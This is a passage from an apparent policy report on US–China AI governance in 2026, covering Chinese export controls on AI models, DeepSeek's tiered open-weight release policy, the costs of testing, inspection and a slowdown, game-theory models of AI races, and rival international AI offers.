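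It is not yet clear how broadly officials would interpret the ban on malicious-code technology. A purpose-built attack program like Artex, which a Chinese engineer published in the summer, seems to be covered. A general model like GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks, but its developer sells it for ordinary programming. If officials applied the ban to general models, the most capable Chinese models could not be open, which would contradict the ministry's assurances about open releases, so a narrow reading seems much more likely. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Dacheng firm who took part in discussions of the draft, told 玉渊谭天 that companies now mainly want to know whether clearer operating instructions will follow.

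### The registration duty

The licence rules are a proposal, but companies have had to register exports since the day the ministries published it. Before exporting any technology on the list, a company must enter the details on a Commerce Ministry website, and this applies even to exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The duty covers three kinds of transaction:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
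- licensing it for use abroad;
- a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control.

The ministry can add others by notice. The company must identify itself, the recipient and the destination country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the deal. The company decides whether its technology is on the list. The ministry says it wants to gauge demand for such exports and guard against risks.

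That form suits a sale to one customer better than an open release. When a company posts weights on a download site, it cannot name the recipients or say what they will do with the model. The ministry can still learn from the registration that a release is coming, which gives officials time to ask the company to wait.

玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) dates that report to 22 October, six days after the registration requirement took effect. The English article calls this an "approval", but the announcement only requires companies to register and sets no safety standard. 玉渊谭天 has an incentive to show the process running smoothly, and neither company's registration is public.

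Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better indication of how little has changed in practice. The company published the weights on 4 November, during the consultation, even though the model has about three trillion parameters and led the open-weight rankings. It isn't clear whether Moonshot registered first.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted the list. Quick adoption would depart from their recent practice. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes an earlier revision of the same catalogue, which the ministry put out for comment on 2 January 2025 and adopted that July. At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect around the end of April 2027. Companies must keep registering until the revised catalogue replaces the temporary duty.

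### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy commits DeepSeek to continue releasing open weights, but changes how the company will decide which models to publish.

DeepSeek will first compare each new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, which customers use through a developer's servers. It will do this separately for hacking, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model with mediocre overall scores can still be the most dangerous in one of these areas. The comparison with closed models may be difficult. Anthropic, for example, doesn't offer Claude in China, so DeepSeek may have to rely on published scores.

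The results put the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk.

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
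| L3 | At or above the level of the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin below the critical threshold, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek will then decide separately whether to offer the model through its own servers and whether to publish the weights, so it can release a model without making it fully open. For example, if a new model beat every open model at hacking but trailed the best closed ones, DeepSeek could offer it online with filters while the committee considered whether to publish the weights. If the committee refused, customers could keep using the online version.

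Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will also test the model without its filters in all four areas. This is the right test for an open release, and Concordia AI's recent evaluation had shown how much difference the filters make. The staff who run these tests must be independent of the staff who manage releases. The ethics committee, which has at least seven members, must approve any L2 or L3 release. DeepSeek says it will also weigh the benefits to defenders, who can run an open model on their own machines.

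The policy would probably not have stopped DeepSeek from releasing its current models. Concordia AI found the August version of V4-Pro less capable than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which would put the model in L1. The stricter requirements will affect DeepSeek only if it catches up with Moonshot and Z.AI, or with the best closed models.

The lowest tier, L1, is the weakest part of the policy because its baseline shifts as new models are released, as in other tests of marginal risk. If Moonshot released a model that could break into a well-defended network, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1 and be exempt from the red-line analysis, even if it could break into most of the same networks.

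The red lines are the only part of DeepSeek's policy that doesn't depend on what competitors do, and the company would do better to apply them in every tier. DeepSeek uses expert judgement, not fixed numerical limits, to decide how close a model is to a red line. That may be sensible while tests are so imprecise, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. The company can also change its policy whenever it likes.

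The three conditions for large models in the government's draft are based on size and general ability, while DeepSeek's policy is based on particular dangers. A model with 2.5 trillion weights and little skill at hacking would need an export licence but might easily pass DeepSeek's process. A smaller model that was exceptionally good at biology would face DeepSeek's strictest test, though it might not need a licence if it stayed out of the top ten.

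### Safety or leverage?

The ministry presents the controls as a safety measure. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure and could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained it. The stated aims include keeping AI under human control. Some entries fit this explanation well, including the two on hacking. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministries also want to prohibit exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens and enhancing their traits, as any government worried about biological weapons might.

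Others see the controls mainly as a way to keep valuable technology under Chinese control and gain an advantage over Washington. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the July consultations were about how to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technologies and star startups. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue would stop other countries from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technologies. 荣 goes further, describing the control list as a bargaining chip for China in international talks on AI governance. Both are Chinese commentators, and 荣 was writing for readers in China, so Americans are not the only ones who see the controls as leverage.

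玉渊谭天 takes the same idea further. It argues that China's numerical limits could become a template for international rules because they apply to everyone, whereas an American rule of January 2025 would have limited exports of chips and some model weights according to the destination country. The ministry's promise of easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, makes this less convincing. 玉渊谭天 also makes a good argument that open weights let many more governments and researchers judge the risks for themselves, because testing a model costs far less than training one.

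The treatment of open weights is the strongest evidence that the rule is meant to give China leverage. A Chinese company that installs a powerful unpublished model for a bank in Malaysia needs an ordinary licence, and the ministry learns the bank's name. If the company instead posts the weights online, where anyone, including criminals, can download them, the licence is automatic. A regulator mainly concerned about misuse would do roughly the opposite. The rule makes much more sense if the aim is to stop foreign rivals from quietly buying Chinese technology while Chinese models continue to spread.

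The ministry's safety concerns may still be sincere. Officials may think, as Webster suggests, that open models are not yet dangerous enough to justify losing the benefits of openness. The UK–US tests of Kimi K3 give this view some support. If officials do think this, the draft prepares for a danger they expect later, and it makes sense to build the licensing system before they need to refuse anyone a license.

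The controls give Beijing fairly weak leverage over the United States. Americans already have stronger closed models, and Beijing can't recall the Chinese weights they have downloaded. The controls would most hurt those who build on open models and expect the next Chinese release to be free, including American startups and many companies in poorer countries. They would also hurt Moonshot and Alibaba, whose businesses depend partly on those users.

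The two readings imply different responses to the next dangerous model. If a Chinese company applies to publish the weights of a model that can do what OpenAI's Astra models did in the British test, a ministry concerned with safety would delay or refuse the release, even though the draft promises an automatic licence. A ministry concerned mainly with leverage would have little reason to intervene unless it was bargaining with Washington at the time.

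## What would testing, inspection or a slowdown cost each side?

Both governments would give up fairly little by accepting testing, and China has a reason to want it because it fears American models that can hack. They would give up more by accepting inspection, because each would have to show its rival how strong it is. They would give up the most by accepting a slowdown, and whether China caught up or stayed behind would depend on the terms. A simple game-theory model suggests that, without good verification, both countries would keep to a slowdown only if they thought an AI disaster would be several times worse than losing the race.

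### Testing

On 2 June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order that asked US AI companies to submit new models for a voluntary 30-day test of their hacking ability before release. According to FDD, Anthropic then released Fable, reportedly a safer version of its Mythos model, without submitting it for the test. The Commerce Department responded that month by banning foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model. It lifted the ban after about three weeks of talks with the company.

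A 30-day test costs an American company up to a month of sales from each new model, though its engineers can keep working on the next one. The ban was harder to plan for. The department cited only undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. A company that expects officials to intervene anyway may prefer a fixed test with a known end date. Large companies can also afford compulsory tests more easily than small rivals, a point Roytburg (2026) makes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* about the rules that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI requested at the UN Security Council in September.

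China's interest in testing grew in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing first treated the model's abilities as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. Chinese officials later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking models, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives China a real incentive to support shared practices on misuse and cyberattacks.

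China would gain much more from a list of the software flaws an American model had found than from a test score alone, because it could use the list to protect its phone networks. But Washington has a reason to withhold the list. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. If the US is planning such operations, it may lose a way into Chinese systems each time it tells China about a flaw.

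China has grounds to see testing as espionage. American officials who examined an unpublished Chinese model would learn where it fails, and US intelligence agencies could use that against whoever runs it. China also suspects that testing could serve containment, with a bad result becoming an excuse to withhold technology. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

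Chinese companies would give up little by agreeing to tests of published weights that outsiders can already test. Good results might also persuade foreign banks and hospitals to use their models. The companies would lose much more if a failed test prevented them from publishing a model's weights.

### Inspection

Inspection would give Washington information it badly wants. American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Inspectors who counted chips in Chinese data centers could find smuggled ones and estimate what Chinese laboratories will be able to train next. Beijing would be revealing where its shortages are, which Washington could use to target its export controls. In return, Chinese inspectors could learn how American companies build their largest computing clusters and which of them do military work. Both governments would get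 earlier warning of models the other side's companies had not released.

The United States can already get some of this information without admitting a Chinese inspector. On 16 November it issued a rule requiring overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American officials should learn more about which Chinese companies rent computing power in places such as Malaysia, so they would have less to gain from mutual inspection.

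In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on each leading company to let outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, inspect it with the same kind of access as an employee. The evaluators would work alongside staff, as some bank supervisors do, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the evaluators have started work and that a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

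An American laboratory that shows its methods to an American evaluator under contract can sue if they leak, but it would have no such protection against an inspector from Beijing. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its models to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf, so it would be very unlikely to let a Chinese official watch it train one. Chinese companies would also have secrets to protect, since an inspector could see their training data and code, or look for evidence of distillation or smuggled chips.

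### Chip controls as a one-sided slowdown

The United States already slows Chinese AI development by banning sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, while accepting no limit itself. American companies that sell closed models benefit from the ban, and Anthropic strongly supports it. Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. In a paper on what the rivalry could look like in 2028, Anthropic credits the controls with helping democracies keep a large lead in computing power. Nvidia has the opposite interest because the ban deprives it of Chinese customers.

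Washington has also loosened the controls. In January 2026 it reopened a route for licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. In the long term, the sales were supposed to keep China dependent on American chips, but IST sees no sign that they have changed China's push to make its own. It also warns that American officials will struggle to audit the chips' use in China.

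Beijing was slow to take up the offer. China's leading AI companies wanted the chips, especially for work that domestic chips couldn't do, but security officials feared dependence on an American supplier. By the May summit, Washington had approved sales to Chinese AI companies and Beijing was holding them up, according to DigiChina. Beijing therefore seems willing to give up some speed for independence. Even so, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September. China probably wants the option to buy American chips without having to rely on them.

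The November rule tightened the controls again by restricting remote access. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centers. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely routes for diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo. ABC News reported that the rule took effect immediately. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates the rule to 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

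Trade diplomacy also influences the controls. On the day of the new rule, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Washington eases or delays controls for the sake of a trade truce, Beijing has little reason to believe they are mainly about safety.

### The American politics of a slowdown

In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development. Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness" and asked for government help with international coordination (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses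 new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit that binds every company equally protects the leader. Anthropic skipped the government's voluntary test in June, but in September it accepted embedded evaluators before its competitors had to. Neither decision shows whether a slowdown is a good idea, but Karpf makes a strong case that the companies shouldn't write the terms themselves.

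Trump rejected the idea several times that autumn. Two days after Amodei's essay, he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, shortly before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China agreed. Xi, standing beside him that day, said that people must keep AI under control. In November Trump accepted "minimum guardrails" but did not define the term and said he would not allow strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

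Trump's administration abruptly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June, so he accepts some government intervention. But he seems to object to standing rules, which would limit his discretion as well as the companies'. If so, he could accept a promise to warn China about incidents much more easily than a legal cap on training.

The new Congress could instead press American companies to slow down, while making it harder for Trump to offer China chips in a deal. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. They can hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump can veto those bills, and a formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Many lawmakers are also tougher than Trump on chips. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for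 AI chip sales to China, and House Democrats are seeking records of the Megaspeed investigation.

If the United States slowed down alone to gain the extra year or two that Dario Amodei wants, it would probably use up its lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years and so would probably require a deal with China. Lifland would pause American research as soon as possible to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and resume slowly if talks failed. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants talks with China while the United States keeps its chip controls.

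### Would a slowdown keep China behind?

Suppose the best models in both countries double on some measure of ability every year, and China's are six months behind. If a treaty stopped both countries at today's American level, China would catch up in six months. If the treaty instead halved both countries' rate of progress, the gap in ability would stay the same size, but China would need 12 months to reach today's American level.

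China should therefore prefer a ceiling, while the United States should prefer a limit on the speed of progress. A ceiling on training compute would also constrain American companies first, because Chinese companies have fewer chips and would take longer to reach it. Amodei's combination of slower progress and continued chip controls is much less attractive to Beijing because it would slow China's software while still denying it the hardware to catch up.

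Even a slowdown might help China. If AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, as Amodei says, the country with the best systems could pull further ahead each year, and a slowdown would stop the gap from widening. How much Beijing would value this depends on whether Chinese officials believe that AI is speeding up its own development. Their first reaction to Mythos Preview suggests that they don't readily accept American companies' warnings.

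A limit on training would also leave China with much of what it wants from AI, because its factories, hospitals and government offices could keep adopting existing models. Lee writes that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leapfrog its rivals, and expects the government to pursue guardrails and faster deployment together. Beijing would probably resist a limit on using AI in industry more than a limit on training larger models.

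A slowdown would put more American than Chinese investment at risk, although American companies could use idle training chips to serve customers. It would reduce the cost of keeping up for companies such as Moonshot, but it would also take away their chance to overtake, which helps them attract investors and staff.

Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When leading is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. It works partly because the laggard can threaten to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. China's short lag probably makes that threat believable, but it may also make American officials afraid to share anything.

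### A game with two players

A simple game shows when two rivals would hold back. Each country either restrains its AI development or races. A country gets 6 if it finishes level with its rival, 10 if it leads and 0 if it trails. A disaster subtracts D from each country's payoff. The chance of a disaster is zero if both restrain development, 10% if one races and 20% if both race. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The table gives one country's average payoff.

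| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 6 | −0.1D |
| **Race** | 10 − 0.1D | 6 − 0.2D |

If the rival restrains, a side does better by racing when 10 − 0.1D > 6, or D < 40. If the rival races, a side does better by racing when 6 − 0.2D > −0.1D, or D < 60. These two thresholds give three kinds of outcome.

| Size of D | If the rival restrains | If the rival races | Result |
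|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Race (8 against 6) | Race (2 against −2) | Both race |
| 50 | Restrain (6 against 5) | Race (−4 against −5) | Each copies the other |
| 80 | Restrain (6 against 2) | Restrain (−8 against −10) | Both restrain |

When D is below 40, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At D = 20, each country ends up with 2, but each would have had 6 if both had shown restraint. When D is between 40 and 60, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each country restrains itself only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Above 60, each country does better by showing restraint, whatever its rival does.

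Much of the academic debate is about which of these cases fits AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that they overestimate the prize and underestimate the danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a "trust dilemma", which matches the middle case. It argues that if superintelligent AI would bring decisive military power, a race for it could lead to a war between great powers as well as a loss of control. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but countries may still race.

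The three cases also appear when the players can change speed at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies whose abilities can exceed a slowly rising level of safety. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. At medium risk the companies may race or hold back, and at high risk they hold back. In the cautious outcome, the leader eventually pauses, but a company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. They suggest that the results may apply to the United States and China. If so, Washington shouldn't expect Beijing to slow down first.

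In January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both, along with Amodei's warning that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### What verification can change

In the middle case, verification helps by making each country more confident that the other will show restraint. Restraint is the better choice for a country when the probability that its rival will also show restraint is at least 3 − D/20. This threshold falls from 75% at D = 45 to 50% at D = 50 and 25% at D = 55, so the more both countries fear a disaster, the less verification they need.

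When D is below 40, knowing that its rival is holding back isn't enough to stop a country from racing, because racing alone gives it the highest payoff. Verification can still work if it exposes cheating early enough for the other country to respond. Suppose that an inspector catches a cheat with probability q, and that the other country then races too, so that both get the payoff for mutual racing. A country gains nothing by cheating if q is at least (40 − D)/(40 + D). This threshold is one in three at D = 20 and 60% at D = 10, and it approaches 100% as D approaches zero.

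Slow detection weakens this protection. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when a company can keep a new model secret for longer, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. That is a reason to verify the models laboratories hold internally as well as those they release. In *Racing to Ruin*, when trust is moderate, faster detection can at first reduce cooperation, because each side waits to see the other stop before stopping itself. Much faster detection restores cooperation. Two governments could reduce this waiting by agreeing on a date to stop together.

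The countries may also disagree about D. If American officials put it at 70 and Chinese officials put it at 30, the United States restrains, China races, and verification only confirms that China is racing. If American officials put D at 50 and know that China's figure is 30, both countries race. But if the American figure is 70 and the Chinese figure is 50, China can safely restrain too, because it knows that the United States is worried enough to restrain whatever China does.

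Beliefs about probability matter in the same way. A government that thinks racing is half as risky as the game assumes has thresholds of 80 and 120 instead of 40 and 60. Evidence of danger could therefore help an agreement as much as inspectors could. Shared test results might persuade a sceptical government, especially if its own experts can repeat the tests. Warnings alone are less persuasive, because each country gains if its rival is frightened into slowing down.

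### When knowing more makes a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early model of an AI race, gives a reason to be careful with transparency. Each team in the model has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can get ahead by cutting safety. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is its enmity towards that team.

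The formulas give the following chances of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the danger, and so, surprisingly, does more information about where each team stands. When every team knows this, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2 because its rival is so close behind.

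This result is about knowing how strong a rival is, not whether it is keeping a promise. Inspection can reveal both, but an inspector who reports only that a data center is within an agreed limit reveals less than one who publishes its chip count. The result also assumes that teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond to one another afterwards. They can respond in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, where openness usually helps. Governments can respond too, so the benefits of checking compliance probably outweigh the danger of revealing each side's strength.

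Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than the victory of a fully hated rival. In the two-country game, that would cap D at about 10, well inside the range where racing dominates. Their model is therefore a poor guide to what governments would do if they feared a disaster much more than defeat.

### What the game leaves out

The United States is ahead, but the two-country game treats the players as equals. Suppose mutual restraint preserves the US lead and is therefore worth 8 to the United States and 4 to China, and nothing else changes. The United States would then keep the deal once D passed 20, but China would keep it only once D passed 60. If the United States shared enough of the benefits to bring both payoffs back to 6, both thresholds would return to 40.

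*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar difference. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. One case is a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, where the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both sides pause. By the paper's formulas, the leader keeps to a mutual pause once the harm from a catastrophe would be 0.4 times the value of a safe win, while the laggard does so only at 2.8 times.

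The upper threshold of 60 depends on the assumption that a second racer doubles the risk. If one country racing alone already creates the full 20% risk, the other gains no safety by holding back, so racing is the best reply to racing however large D is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion with a different model, in which the fear of coming second cancels the deterrent effect of even an enormous shared catastrophe. Under the changed assumption, mutual restraint can still be stable, from a lower threshold of 20, but only if each country trusts the other. Verification would then matter whenever D is above 20.

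The game also assumes that mutual restraint carries no risk of disaster, which is too optimistic because criminals can already download capable models. But the thresholds don't change if this danger adds the same probability of disaster to every outcome. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications in their own model that also apply here, including that it has no option between pausing and racing and leaves out other countries. They expect additional players to make a pause harder to sustain.

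Companies and politicians can also have different incentives from their country as a whole. A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, however many people a disaster harms, so a company may race at a level of risk that would make its government stop. Elections also skew incentives, because Trump would get the credit for an AI boom before his term ends in January 2029, while a successor would have to deal with a disaster that came later.

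## Whose AI safety rules are other countries being asked to adopt?

China asks other countries to join a new AI organisation in Shanghai and build on its open models. The United States asks them to buy American systems and keep global rules to a minimum. Several governments have accepted parts of both offers, neither of which includes a rule against publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A US–China limit on publication would therefore affect many countries that had no say in it, including some whose developers could undo it.

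### The Chinese offer

In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at an annual AI conference in Shanghai. The government also released its Global AI Governance Action Plan there, Geopolitechs reported. The plan's 13 points range from infrastructure to norms for using AI, according to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026). President Xi Jinping promoted WAICO that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes the United States. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

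Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No major Western democracy signed. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). By 9 November, 新华网 reported, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had been the first to ratify the agreement, though officials were still setting the organisation up.

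So far WAICO looks more like a development agency than a regulator. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* explains that a Council of members will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. WAICO will work on training and research, support the UN, and match AI suppliers with countries that need AI, including through joint open-source projects. None of this involves testing models or limiting their release, although the Council can create working groups and could take up safety rules later.

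Xi opened the 2026 conference with a speech the day after the signing (Xi, 2026). He called for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and said that AI must be secure, controllable and always under human control. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training averages fewer than ten places per country each year across more than a hundred developing countries, and the free models are worth far more to most of them.

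China has also won some support for open models in APEC, which includes the United States. At a meeting China hosted in Chengdu a week after the speech, APEC members encouraged one another to support open-source models that use strong security measures during development and deployment. They didn't define those measures or say how a developer could keep them in place after releasing the weights.

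### The American offer

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before Li's proposal. The plan promised to export American AI to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, partly because these models could become global standards. Both governments had this idea, but Chinese companies have done more to carry it out.

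An executive order issued the same day created an export program in which groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department is setting up an office as the main gateway for these sales, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the department chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft and IBM. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, adds that the consortia get priority in export reviews. Months earlier, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned that the program could approve deals that companies would make anyway.

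The department's November chip rule, which Johnson described, came out in the same week. It added licence requirements for five countries: Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which were founding members of WAICO, and Singapore and Thailand, which had not joined. The department was worried about smuggling, not WAICO membership. Still, an Indonesian minister who reads both announcements has a good reason to keep a Chinese supplier as well.

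Washington has also tried to stop international bodies from writing AI rules. Before G20 technology ministers met in North Carolina in September 2026, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026).

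G20 ministers adopted a non-binding American text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), with support from China and Russia. They agreed to apply each industry's existing rules where appropriate, to limit new regulation to gaps in those rules, and to consider the downsides of delaying useful technology. The principles do not contain the word "safety". They also do not urge countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies, although *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (The Star, 2026), a Bloomberg report, said they did. In a separate statement, the G20 ministers (2026) said that consumers would decide which AI models best met their needs.

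China could easily sign the principles because they call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology. Its diplomats use similar language. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Guo said that China respects the digital sovereignty of all countries. Brazil and Indonesia, which had signed the WAICO agreement seven weeks earlier, are also G20 members. South Africa belongs to both groups, but Trump had excluded it from the year's G20 meetings, as the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* recounts. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their Miami summit, which Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December.

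### What each side means by safety

Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security, as Webster points out, and Chinese officials apply it to anything from a chatbot's political answers to a cyberattack. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. In practice, this supports each government's claim to decide what chatbots may tell its citizens. The Trump administration also cares about political content. In its 2025 plan, it told federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models were free of ideological bias, and it asked CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The two governments each see the other's politics as a defect in a model and are unlikely to settle that argument, but they don't have to do so to cooperate against hacking or biological weapons.

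The American and Chinese governments' views are closest on misuse. Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use, and American officials test models for skills that would help hackers and weapon-makers. The governments differ more over whom they fear, with Washington worried about Chinese and other foreign users of American models and Beijing worried that those models will be used against China.

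Xi's remarks on loss of control are harder to interpret. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. But she notes that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She is unsure whether Chinese leaders share AI safety researchers' fear of systems that pursue the wrong goals. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing takes safety more seriously now that Chinese models are near the frontier, although it still places only modest requirements on the models themselves.

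The American government is ambivalent too. Its 2025 plan called for research into how to understand and control advanced AI, but the government has shown no interest in an international rule on this. At the G20 meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm. That advice would rule out laws to prepare for a loss of control, which is hypothetical until it happens.

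Each government also accuses the other of using safety or security to disguise commercial and strategic aims. Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", presumably referring to American chip controls. Shortly before the G20 meeting, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its strongest models from China. China has since proposed export controls of its own, partly on security grounds, so governments such as Kenya's or Brazil's can reasonably suspect both countries' motives.

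### Summits, the UN and the safety institutes

Both governments have taken part in international AI summits since 2023, but they have not always signed the results.

| Meeting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
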